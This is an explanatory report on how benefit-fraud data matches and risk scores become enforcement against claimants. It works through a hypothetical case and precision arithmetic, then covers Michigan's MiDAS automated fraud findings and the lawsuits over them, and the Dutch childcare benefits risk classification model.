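# How fraud risk scores become enforcement against citizens

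## The steps from a fraud flag to enforcement

Governments that pay benefits use software to flag people or claims as suspect. The software compares a claimant's records with those of employers, banks or tax offices, or it estimates from past cases how likely a claim is to be false. Because a flag doesn't prove anything by itself, officials should investigate it and hear the person before deciding whether that person owes money or has committed fraud. In several countries, agencies have skipped some of those steps or treated them as a formality, and people have lost income and run up debts because of suspicions that nobody had checked. In these cases the suspicion became an operational fact, meaning that the agency acted on it as if someone had established it.

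These tools are meant to reduce real losses. *Payment Integrity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that federal agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments for the 2025 fiscal year, including about $153 billion in overpayments. Not all of that is welfare. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24.3 million people. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) put overpayments at £9.9 billion for the year to March 2026, or 3.2% of benefit spending, excluding the tax authority's losses on Child Benefit. In *Code and Consequences* (2026), the law professor Michele Gilman cites an estimate that $100–135 billion was stolen from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, and attributes benefits fraud today largely to criminal syndicates that use stolen identities.

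Agencies can't check every claim by hand, so they use fraud flags to decide where to use the staff they have. To produce its statistics, DWP has trained staff interview a random sample of claimants and review their evidence. The latest round covered 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). Some agencies are also losing staff. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which pays a large wage subsidy through the tax system, shrank from about 102,000 employees to about 74,000 during 2025, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*.

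### One claim, from match to collection

Ruth, an invented claimant in an American state, loses her job and draws unemployment benefit for eight weeks. She then starts work at a bakery, tells the agency, and stops claiming, as the rules require. She earns $2,600 in the five weeks left in that quarter.

The bakery reports wages to the state every quarter, and the agency compares the state's wage records with its own list of people who received benefits. Ruth appears in both. This comparison is a data match, which flags a person when two sets of records conflict. Somebody has to write the rule that defines a conflict, such as "flag anyone with more than $1,000 in wages in a quarter with benefit payments". A rule-based check can also use a single file, for example to find one bank account behind thirty claims. A risk score is a number estimating how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent,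 which the agency uses to rank or select cases. Suppose Ruth's score is 0.81, because many past claims that ended in a new job turned out to contain unreported wages.

A match or a rule points to a particular fact that an official can check, such as whether Ruth earned money in the weeks she claimed for. A score is based on Ruth's resemblance to other people, so there may be no single fact to check. Gilman distinguishes systems that compare data to find discrepancies from those that use machine learning to predict what type of person is more likely to commit fraud.

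Agencies often chain these steps together. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the IRS picks returns for postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a wage subsidy. Software compares each return that claims children for the credit with outside data and the taxpayer's filing history. Returns with signs of a problem are analyzed further and given a risk score, which is one important factor in which of them the IRS selects. Between the 2008 and 2015 tax years, 78% of returns claiming the credit received no score.

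Ruth's case enters a queue, and an official opens it. This counts as human review if the official examines the case and has the power to reject the flag, though researchers have had to test how often people overrule a score in practice. The process is easiest to stop at this point with an upfront check, which means looking at other evidence before anyone contacts Ruth or takes money from her. For example, one call to the bakery would settle her start date.

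American law requires roughly this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), guidance to state agencies, obliges staff to verify a match independently, tell the claimant about the conflicting information and give her a chance to rebut it before deciding. For matching programmes that involve federal records, the Privacy Act (*Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552a* of the U.S. Code) defines independent verification as confirming the amount of the income, whether the person actually had access to it, and the period when she had it. In Ruth's case the amount is correct and the only problem is the period.

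If nobody calls the bakery, the agency may impose a suspension, which stops a payment while a case is open and before any finding. The Labor Department forbids states to do this on a match alone to people already drawing unemployment benefit. Ruth has stopped claiming, so she has no payment to suspend. But when the IRS audits a family's EITC claim, it generally holds back the credit part of the refund until it receives the documents.

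A letter then goes to Ruth's old address, giving her ten days to send payslips for all thirteen weeks of the quarter.

When the ten days run out, the agency issues a determination, the formal decision that a person was not entitled to benefits or committed fraud. The agency made a default finding against Ruth because she did not reply in time. It has no evidence that her claim was wrong. Under the Labor Department's guidance, a written determination must give the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the way to appeal. The guidance also requires a member of staff to make any finding of fraud, because that involves judging credibility and intent. Ruth can appeal by a separate deadline, but the agency sends the letter explaining this to her old address too.

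The agency then works out the overpayment debt, the sum it says Ruth must repay. It has only her quarterly wage total of $2,600, so it spreads that evenly over thirteen weeks. This assigns her $200 a week, including for the eight weeks when she had no job. If her benefit should fall by a dollar for every dollar earned, the agency calculates that she owes 8 × $200 = $1,600. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1* generally rules this method out where a state lacks the information to assign wages to particular weeks. If the determination also alleges fraud, a penalty of at least 15% brings the bill to at least $1,840.

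The last step is recovery, in which the state can deduct the overpaid money from any later benefit. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 20-21, Change 1* also requires states to recover certain kinds of overpayment through the Treasury Offset Program, a federal program that deducts debts from payments such as tax refunds. Where the law allows, an agency may seize part of a debtor's wages or refer the case for prosecution. The person who handles collection sees a name, an amount and a determination, but not the quarterly wage file that started the case.

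Ruth's case hardened in more than one place, and there are four common ways for it to happen:

- A warning can drop off when one office passes a score to another, so that "0.81, needs checking" arrives as "high risk".
- The burden of proof can move to the claimant, who may have little to work with, since a person told only that her score was 0.73 cannot verify or test it, as Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out.
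- The agency can read silence as an admission.
- Staff or software can copy a fraud label into other systems, where, Gilman warns, it may follow a person for life and limit access to housing and jobs.

### Fraud and error

Ruth's claim was correct. Many flagged claims really are wrong, and then it matters a great deal why.

DWP sorts overpayments into three classes. Official error is a mistake or delay by the state. Claimant error means that the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, with no evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Fraud involves the same conduct, but there is evidence or suspicion of intent, and the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand how it affected the benefit. A match against wage data can show that two figures differ but not whether the claimant intended to deceive, so a forgotten form and a deliberate lie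 can look identical in a database.

That definition covers suspected fraud. DWP's methodology note says that the estimates do not measure proven fraud, and that investigators preparing a prosecution have to gather evidence that proves it beyond reasonable doubt. In the US, GAO's *Fraud in the Federal Government* defines fraud more strictly, as obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, as determined by a court or other adjudicative body. On GAO's scale, a case remains "potential fraud" when an agency detects it, when investigators take it up, and even after formal proceedings have begun.

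Fraud totals vary widely depending on how fraud is defined, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it counts. US agencies reported $4.5 billion of confirmed fraud for fiscal year 2021. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated the government's annual losses to fraud, across all programmes, at $233–521 billion. Part of the gap is fraud that nobody caught or proved, and part is bad bookkeeping. The Defense Department, for example, reported at least $1.1 billion of confirmed fraud to one body and zero to another for the same year.

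A fraud label affects how much a person owes and whether the debt can be forgiven. An American state can waive some unemployment overpayments, for instance where the claimant was not at fault and repayment would be unfair. It can never waive one caused by fraud, and it must add a penalty of at least 15%, according to *Understanding and Improving Overpayment Waivers for Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Benefits* by the National Employment Law Project (NELP). An earlier brief (NELP, 2023) said it was common practice in many states to classify most overpayments as fraud with little evidence of intent. NELP campaigns for workers, and the brief gives no count of these cases.

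### What the numbers do

In this hypothetical example, an agency pays 100,000 claims, and 2% of them are wrong. That share is called the base rate. The agency's system flags 70% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In payment | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| Recorded as wrong | 1,400 | 1,960 | 3,360 |

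The second row gives the precision, which is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Here it is 1,400 out of 6,300, or 22%. The other 4,900 flags, nearly four in five, fall on people whose claims are correct. This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching a large share of the wrong ones.

The third row adds default findings. Suppose that 40% of the wrongly flagged people, or 1,960, miss the deadline, and that the agency records them as having claimed wrongly. Suppose also, generously, that officials clear every innocent person who replies and catch every flagged claim that is wrong. The agency's records now show 3,360 confirmed cases from 6,300 flags, a hit rate of 53%, but 58% of those cases involve innocent people.

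How bad this gets depends heavily on the base rate, and real ones vary. DWP found that 2 in 100 State Pension claims were overpaid, 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit), and 21 in 100 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Run the invented system on a benefit where 21% of claims are wrong and it produces 14,700 true flags and 3,950 false ones, a precision of 79%. With the same missed deadlines, about 10% of the confirmed cases would be innocent. A tool that works tolerably on one benefit can do a lot of damage on another. (The 21 in 100 includes overpayments that were the department's own fault, so the base rate for fraud alone is lower.)

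A manager who sees only the 53% will conclude that the system is right more often than not. The figure also rises when the letters get worse. If 60% of the wrongly flagged people fail to reply instead of 40%, the recorded hit rate rises from 53% to 69%, even with the same software and the same claimants. An office that phoned wrongly flagged people and cleared them would see its hit rate fall towards 22%, and might have to explain the drop.

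### Silence in real records

The invented 40% is plausible. The IRS closed nearly 260,000 EITC audits in fiscal year 2022, according to *EITC Audits* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the agency. Almost 38% closed with no response from the taxpayer, which usually means that the IRS disallows the credit. Another 25% closed after the taxpayer took part but neither agreed with the result nor appealed. Nearly 18% ended with no change to the return.

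If a taxpayer doesn't respond to an audit, the IRS's software can take the case from creation through the formal notice to closing without an examiner, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The head of the Service suspects that many audits go unanswered because taxpayers have trouble with the process, not only because they are ineligible for what they claimed. Between October 2022 and July 2023, only 44% of callers reached a person on the telephone line that most audited taxpayers had to rely on.

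Many of the people who didn't reply may not have been entitled to what they claimed, though. Guyton and colleagues cite an IRS estimate that 43–50% of EITC claimants claimed too much, far above the 2% base rate in the example, and the IRS selects riskier returns for audit. People may not reply because they know their claim is false, or because they are confused or overwhelmed. Guyton and colleagues conclude that intentional fraud generally cannot be distinguished from confusion using the available data. In later years, audited taxpayers were less likely to claim the credit than similar people whom the IRS had not audited. The audits may have deterred improper claims, or led eligible families to give up money they were owed.

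In Britain, when a claimant in DWP's random sample does not send the requested evidence and the claim ends, statisticians assume fraud and look at the case again after four months. Until recently, Universal Credit claimants who came back had their payments restored without further checks, so the assumed fraud stayed in the figures. Now staff ask returning claimants for the missing evidence, and if it supports the claim, statisticians remove the assumed fraud. This change cut the Universal Credit fraud figure for the year to March 2025 by £130 million. That is about 2% of the roughly £6.2 billion in total Universal Credit overpayments that year, but it covers only people who returned and produced the evidence. Most of those who never came back, for whatever reason, are still counted as fraud.

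Records like these can also become training data. More than half of the 3,360 confirmed cases in the invented example are people whose claims were correct but who did not answer a letter. If the agency trains a new risk model on those cases, the model will give high scores to people with traits associated with not answering letters, perhaps frequent moves or poor English. Many of them will miss the deadline too, and the new records will make the model look accurate. Meanwhile, the 600 wrong claims that the old system missed will be labelled as honest in the training data. Checking a random sample of claims helps with the missed cases, but people who did not reply will still be mislabelled unless reviewers record "did not reply" separately from "claimed wrongly". DWP does record the reason, under the heading "Failure to provide evidence/engage", but still counts the money as fraud.

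## Michigan: unemployment fraud findings issued by computer, 2013–2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of fraud, often without an official looking at the evidence. MiDAS compared records, sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, issued findings about their intent and began collecting the money. The state later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Ruth's invented case follows much the same course, but Michigan's penalties were far higher.

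Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it ordered the system. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's Auditor General had found that it failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The contract cost more than $47 million, and the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud (Undark, *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*). CSG Government Solutions, a contractor, recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff hesitated to make fraud findings because they thought them too punitive (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*). The court's opinion also gives the fullest account of how the system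 worked.

### How MiDAS reached a finding

A case usually started in one of two ways, neither of which needed a risk score. A former employer could object to a claim, for example by reporting that the worker had quit and so did not qualify. Or a data match could show that someone had received both wages and unemployment benefits in the same quarter.

The agency asked employers to break wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks, the same "income spreading" that produced Ruth's debt. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency later alleged that he had made $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including those when he was out of work, according to Undark. Another claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed her earnings as $733.45 a week for 13 consecutive weeks. The district court said that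 such an average can be a reasonable way to investigate an overpayment, but that a fraud finding based on nothing else is "neither fair nor impartial".

When a worker and an employer disagreed about why a job had ended, MiDAS defaulted to the employer's version, according to Anthony Paris, a lawyer who represented hundreds of the accused. Carmelita Colvin, who had worked for a cleaning company near Detroit, received a demand for more than $13,000 in 2014 because her employer had reported that she quit. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

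After a flag, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. It mentioned a question of eligibility but did not set out the evidence. It had two questions: whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, and "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" The second came with eight possible answers, none of which was that the claimant had met the conditions. Judge Alice Batchelder sets out what followed from each answer in her partial dissent in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023):

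| Reply to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| I needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| I had not yet been paid when I reported; I gave net pay instead of gross; I did not understand how to report; I thought my employer reported my earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

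MiDAS ignored a "no" to the first question, so someone could deny lying, tick "I needed the money", which is true of most people who have lost a job, and still be found to have committed intentional fraud. A victim of identity theft would naturally tick "someone else filed my claim" and get the same result. Under state law, the agency could find fraud only if a misrepresentation was intentional, and MiDAS had no way to establish intent.

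Claimants had 10 days to reply to the questionnaire online or 14 by post. Many had no reason to expect one, because MiDAS searched claims going back six years and some people had stopped drawing benefits long before. For people who had chosen paperless contact, the agency posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent a generic email that asked them to check the account but did not mention fraud. It sent paper questionnaires to the last address on file, even when earlier mail to that address had been returned.

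Claimants who did not return the questionnaire received a default finding. The U.S. Department of Labor found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it reviewed had been decided automatically in this way.

### The bill, and how the state collected it

MiDAS then sent three documents. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The second said the claimant had intentionally misled the agency, but gave no reasons. The third was a bill. The first two had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither referred to the other.

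For an overpayment of $500 or more, the penalty was four times that amount, and interest was 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in a later lawsuit, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Stephen Geskey, a former head of the agency, testified that no other state had a penalty that high and that most charged 10–15%. The Labor Department found that most of the recovery actions it reviewed were for more than $10,000, and some exceeded $180,000.

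If nobody appealed within 30 days, the finding became final. MiDAS then sent a demand for payment and, if the person didn't pay, a request to the federal and state tax authorities to divert the person's refunds. The agency could then take part of the person's wages. Kristen Mendyk had moved out of the house where the agency was sending her letters. The agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refund and pay between 2014 and 2016, and she said she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017.

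The head of the collection unit testified that she had no power to stop proceedings, according to the district court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. When callers disputed a fraud finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between the two lines. In bankruptcy cases, another unit assembled files so that the state's lawyers could oppose cancelling the debt, and nobody there checked whether the fraud finding was sound. Mendyk and Cole both signed court settlements admitting fraud, in cases that had begun with an employer's objection or a discrepancy in records.

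The harm went beyond the debts. Brian Russell, an electrician, lost $11,000 from his tax refund, declared bankruptcy, went without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement before a judge dismissed the charge. Colvin earned a degree in criminal justice, but a sheriff's office refused to hire her because of the fraud finding and the unpaid debt. Some people also faced criminal charges, which the state dropped against 186 people in July 2017, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

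Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS launched, according to *Automated Stategraft* by the law professor Rachael Kohl. Batchelder instead measures the agency's operating fund, which grew by $152 million while the agency used MiDAS. Neither figure proves that the agency set out to raise money from false findings, but the rising balances would have given managers little reason to worry.

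### What the staff did

Employees still had some role in the process. Each case passed through stages, from "created" to "issue closed", and the system recorded either an employee's name or, if the software had made the change, the word "batch". An employee could perform any stage except generating the questionnaire.

This makes it hard to tell how many cases a person reviewed. An employee might only have clicked a box to record that no reply had come, and employees who issued findings could use the same decision rules as the software. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires in 2012 but not two later ones, which he apparently took for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee entered his old answers and opened the cases. About four hours later, "batch" closed them with findings of fraud. One employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic decision-making in his file, and another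 swore that she had decided the cases herself. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

### The reviews and their denominators

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a partial review in 2016. The state had counted 53,633 computer-flagged cases, re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) described the 93% as the error rate in automatically decided cases, so Kohl and others should not have applied it to every MiDAS finding.

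The state finished a fuller review in August 2017. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had started with the computer but gone to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 reversals. If the 2016 batch lay wholly within the 40,195, reviewers reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-resolved cases.

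Reports on MiDAS use several totals, which count different things:

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 67,740 | Fraud findings in which MiDAS played some part; the court called them individuals | District court |
| 62,784 | Findings with a penalty that nobody appealed | Talent Investment Agency |
| 53,633 | Computer-flagged cases, as the state counted them in 2016 | Michigan Building Trades |
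| 49,910 | People behind the cases in the 2017 review, some with more than one case | Talent Investment Agency |
| 40,195 | Unappealed findings that the computer resolved | Talent Investment Agency |

The first row is probably a count of cases. A further 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, and adding them to the 62,784 gives 67,739, one short of the court's figure. The often-quoted 40,000 has two sources. In May 2017 the agency spoke of "roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people", an estimate superseded by its August count of people. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reported that the state had reversed findings against nearly 40,000 residents.

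The 44% error rate for findings that involved staff is more fairly compared with the 85% rate for computer-only findings than with the 93%, because the 44% and 85% come from the same completed review. Even so, the gap can't be credited to human involvement alone. Cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start. The groups are also not cleanly separated. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of all the findings might have resulted from "auto-adjudication" in the sense used by the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit, but by its own 2017 count the computer had resolved 64% of the unappealed ones. Involving staff was not enough to prevent frequent errors, since reviewers threw out nearly half of the findings that an investigator had handled.

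By May 2017, reviewers had re-examined 14,454 fraud cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, according to an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. In another 15%, the agency got new information by contacting claimants, which it could have done before accusing them of fraud. In 5%, there had been no overpayment.

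A reversal did not always mean that the claim had been correct. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't. Under the first lawsuit's settlement, they overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. Some of those people may have lied, but the agency had no adequate evidence that they did, and without intent it had no basis for the penalty.

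### Why appeals did not stop it

People appealed only about 7% of the findings through to a resolution. Many learned of the accusation after the 30 days to appeal had passed, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. The letters gave a telephone number, but the state's Auditor General found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered, Undark reports. Russell said he called "probably hundreds of times" before he reached someone, who told him he was too late.

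In an April 2016 audit, the Auditor General gave its most serious rating to the agency's failure to gather supporting information and tell claimants the facts and reasons behind an accusation. It also found that the agency handled returned mail poorly. Even a person who receives the letter can't easily prepare an appeal without knowing which week or which employer is in dispute.

Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases, according to an earlier audit of MiDAS that the Auditor General released in February 2016. That figure doesn't cover fraud appeals, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but an agency losing that often had reason to examine how it was making decisions.

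According to Batchelder, claimants arrived at hearings without the agency's evidence, because MiDAS was not accessible there and there were no paper copies. The agency later began writing privately to judges to explain its findings, and when some judges objected, the agency removed them from fraud appeals. A claimant who won got only her own finding reversed, and MiDAS could apply the same rule to someone else the next night.

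Warnings from inside the agency did not stop the automatic fraud findings for a long time either. Geskey, by then a policy adviser, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the decision rules for fraud, though the record does not show clearly which director he told. Sharon Moffett-Massey, director from April 2014, had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Claimants had sued in federal court four months earlier. In September the Labor Department told her that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, and she replied that her staff could find no such rule. The department's formal report that November found that the practice broke federal law.

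### Three lawsuits

*Zynda v. Arwood*, filed in April 2015 against state officials in their official capacity, was settled in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review the fraud findings and not to return to automatic ones. The settlement made binding what the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) described as practices in place since August 2015. People could get their findings reversed and their money back, but not compensation for a lost house or a bankruptcy.

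*Cahoo v. SAS*, filed in March 2017, sought damages from officials and contractors. In 2019 the federal appeals court let the plaintiffs pursue one claim, that the state had taken people's property without due process (fair notice and a chance to be heard). The plaintiffs tried to represent everyone with a MiDAS finding. The district court saw strong evidence that the system's procedures fell below basic constitutional standards, but in December 2020 it refused to certify a class because people's experiences varied too much. Some never got a notice, while someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. The court thought that people whose fraud findings rested solely on not replying might make a workable class, but that the named plaintiffs in that group were unsuitable, mainly because they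 had not listed the lawsuit in their bankruptcy papers. A month later Suzette Heathcote, whom MiDAS had flagged through income spreading, asked to take over as representative, but the courts held that she had waited too long.

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the two remaining officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The majority agreed that it "does not make sense" for a computer program to make findings about intent. But none of the four remaining plaintiffs had been drawing benefits when the state issued its fraud findings. The state took their money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal, and no earlier case clearly prohibited that. Judge Batchelder would have let a jury decide. In her view, the state deprived people of their rights when it issued the finding,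 so the questionnaire was their only protection beforehand.

The majority called MiDAS's output an "internal fraud red flag" that marked people for further review, while Judge Batchelder called it a guilty verdict with a penalty attached. Her description better fits the people who missed the deadline, because after 30 days collection could begin without any review. The ruling ended the case against the officials, but claims against CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that designed the platform, were still pending.

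*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in state court in 2015, was the suit that produced compensation. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit for suing the state ran from the date the agency first took a person's money, not from the date of the finding. This allowed the case, which a lower court had dismissed as late, to proceed, but it excluded people whose money the agency had started taking more than six months before the suit. In 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The parties settled for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. According to Carr, it covered about 3,000 people, which works out to roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

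### After the automatic findings

The agency has said that only trained staff have made fraud determinations since August 2015. A 2017 state law required better notices and extended free legal help to people accused of fraud. The legislature also cut the penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%, which Kohl notes is still among the highest in the country. Federal guidance from November 2023 bars states from using automated systems to make determinations without human review.

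The agency kept using MiDAS to process claims. During the pandemic it made the opposite error, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some from people in prison, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The state hired Deloitte to build a replacement system, which the agency planned to have working by 2025.

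In March 2020 the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people charged through MiDAS. The state's own review had left a similar number of unappealed findings, about 18,700, in place. Kohl, who represented some of the accused, wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treated the findings against them as final.

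## The Netherlands: childcare benefit parents treated as fraudsters, 2013–2019

From about 2013 to 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefit payments, reclaimed whole years of benefit over small faults in paperwork, and treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters. Thousands ended up with debts they could not pay. Officials decided these cases themselves, unlike in Michigan, where a computer could find a person guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

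Some parents came under suspicion because of a computer program, the risk classification model, which ranked applications by how likely they were to contain an error. Others did because of tips about their nursery or childminder. (English accounts sometimes confuse the model with SyRI, a separate Dutch system that combined files from several agencies to look for fraud and that a court stopped in February 2020. SyRI did not select these parents.)

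Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder for parents who work or study. The share ranges from 33.3% for high earners to 96% for people on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits office pays in advance, usually before checking anything, and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents get their money quickly, but they can face a bill later if their hours or income change. Criminals also exploit the system. One group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and collected benefits in their names. Politicians had been pressing the office to fight fraud since 2011, and the "Bulgarian fraud" added to the pressure, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection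 authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

### How the model scored applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ran every month just before the office paid out rent and childcare benefits, according to a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister responsible for benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). It scored new applications and changes to existing ones. A high score did not always lead to a review, because the office left out claims that staff had recently checked and claims where the parent had an objection pending.

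Analysts trained the model on past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. It assigned points for each indicator, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. No single indicator could produce a high score. The analysts kept adding examples and changing the indicators, so the same application could get a different score a few months later. The tax authority kept no records of how it trained the model before March 2016, which limits what anyone can establish about the early years.

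The model did not distinguish between "incorrect" applications from fraudsters and those from parents who had guessed their working hours wrongly. The tax authority therefore described the model's purpose as supervision, not fraud detection. Amnesty International still classes it as fraud monitoring, because the authority's 2016 policy documents treated supervision as a way to catch both mistakes and abuse early.

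The model mostly picked out poor single parents. The figures below come from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official study that the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022. It compares the childcare applicants whom staff reviewed because of the model with everyone receiving the benefit.

| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
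| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the care claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Average distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Median time since the applicant's citizen number was activated | 2 years | 28 years |

Some of the indicators bear directly on whether a parent qualifies. The benefit is for parents who work or study, so a claim for a very large number of hours is worth checking. In 9% of the selected cases, municipal records showed the child living somewhere other than with the applicant, compared with 1% of all recipients, according to an annex to the study, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Other indicators relate more to a parent's circumstances than to her claim. The score was supposed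 to estimate how likely an error was, but the official study partly explains its tilt towards poor families by how large an error could be, since these families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments.

On average, non-Dutch applicants made up 4% of recipients and 21% of those selected, so they were about six times as likely as Dutch applicants to be selected. The model had an indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch, which counted people with a second nationality as Dutch. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016. The analysts dropped it in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. It is unclear how much of the sixfold difference this indicator caused, because the model weighed its indicators together and non-Dutch applicants may have stood out on others. One of the other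 indicators was the age of the citizen number, which an internal assessment described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

The study shows who the model selected but not how many of their applications turned out to be wrong, so it doesn't give the model's precision. The study recommends that future models use random samples or control groups, which would have made it possible to measure this.

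### What the reviewers knew

Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they received the top 100 each month. The benefits office also described a different rule: staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then the next highest. The official study counted about 26,000 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 360 a month, so a limit of 100 cannot have applied throughout.

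The reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax authority confirmed in writing that reviewers did not know why the system had selected a case. They had no particular discrepancy to check, so they had to search the whole claim for faults. Under the rules then in force, a parent could lose the entire benefit over a small fault.

Reviewers could also clear the claim. When a claim was selected, the benefits office held back the draft decision and the payment until a reviewer had finished, and the reviewer often asked the parent for documents. If everything was in order, the office released the money with any arrears. The office's director told investigators that the aim was to catch errors early, before they grew into large repayment demands at the end of the year. For parents with complete paperwork, the harm may have been limited to a late payment, although that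 can be serious for someone earning €15,000.

### Tips, CAF teams and the FSV blacklist

In 2013 the tax authority also set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team drawn from several departments to look for people who organised fraud. In childcare, this often meant the owner of a nursery or an agency that placed children with childminders. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a case could start when the municipal health service, the police or another tax department reported timesheets that didn't add up, incomplete contracts, or too many children with one childminder. Several log-ins to the benefits website from one internet address, each with a different citizen number, could also start a case.

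Staff then ran a database query on the parents connected to the tip. The query could cover their nationality, date of immigration and income, and whether their post had come back undelivered. In a "quick scan", staff summarised the results and considered how alike the parents were, because the office thought that family ties or a shared nationality could point to organised fraud. The data protection authority found no evidence that nationality had ever helped in such an investigation.

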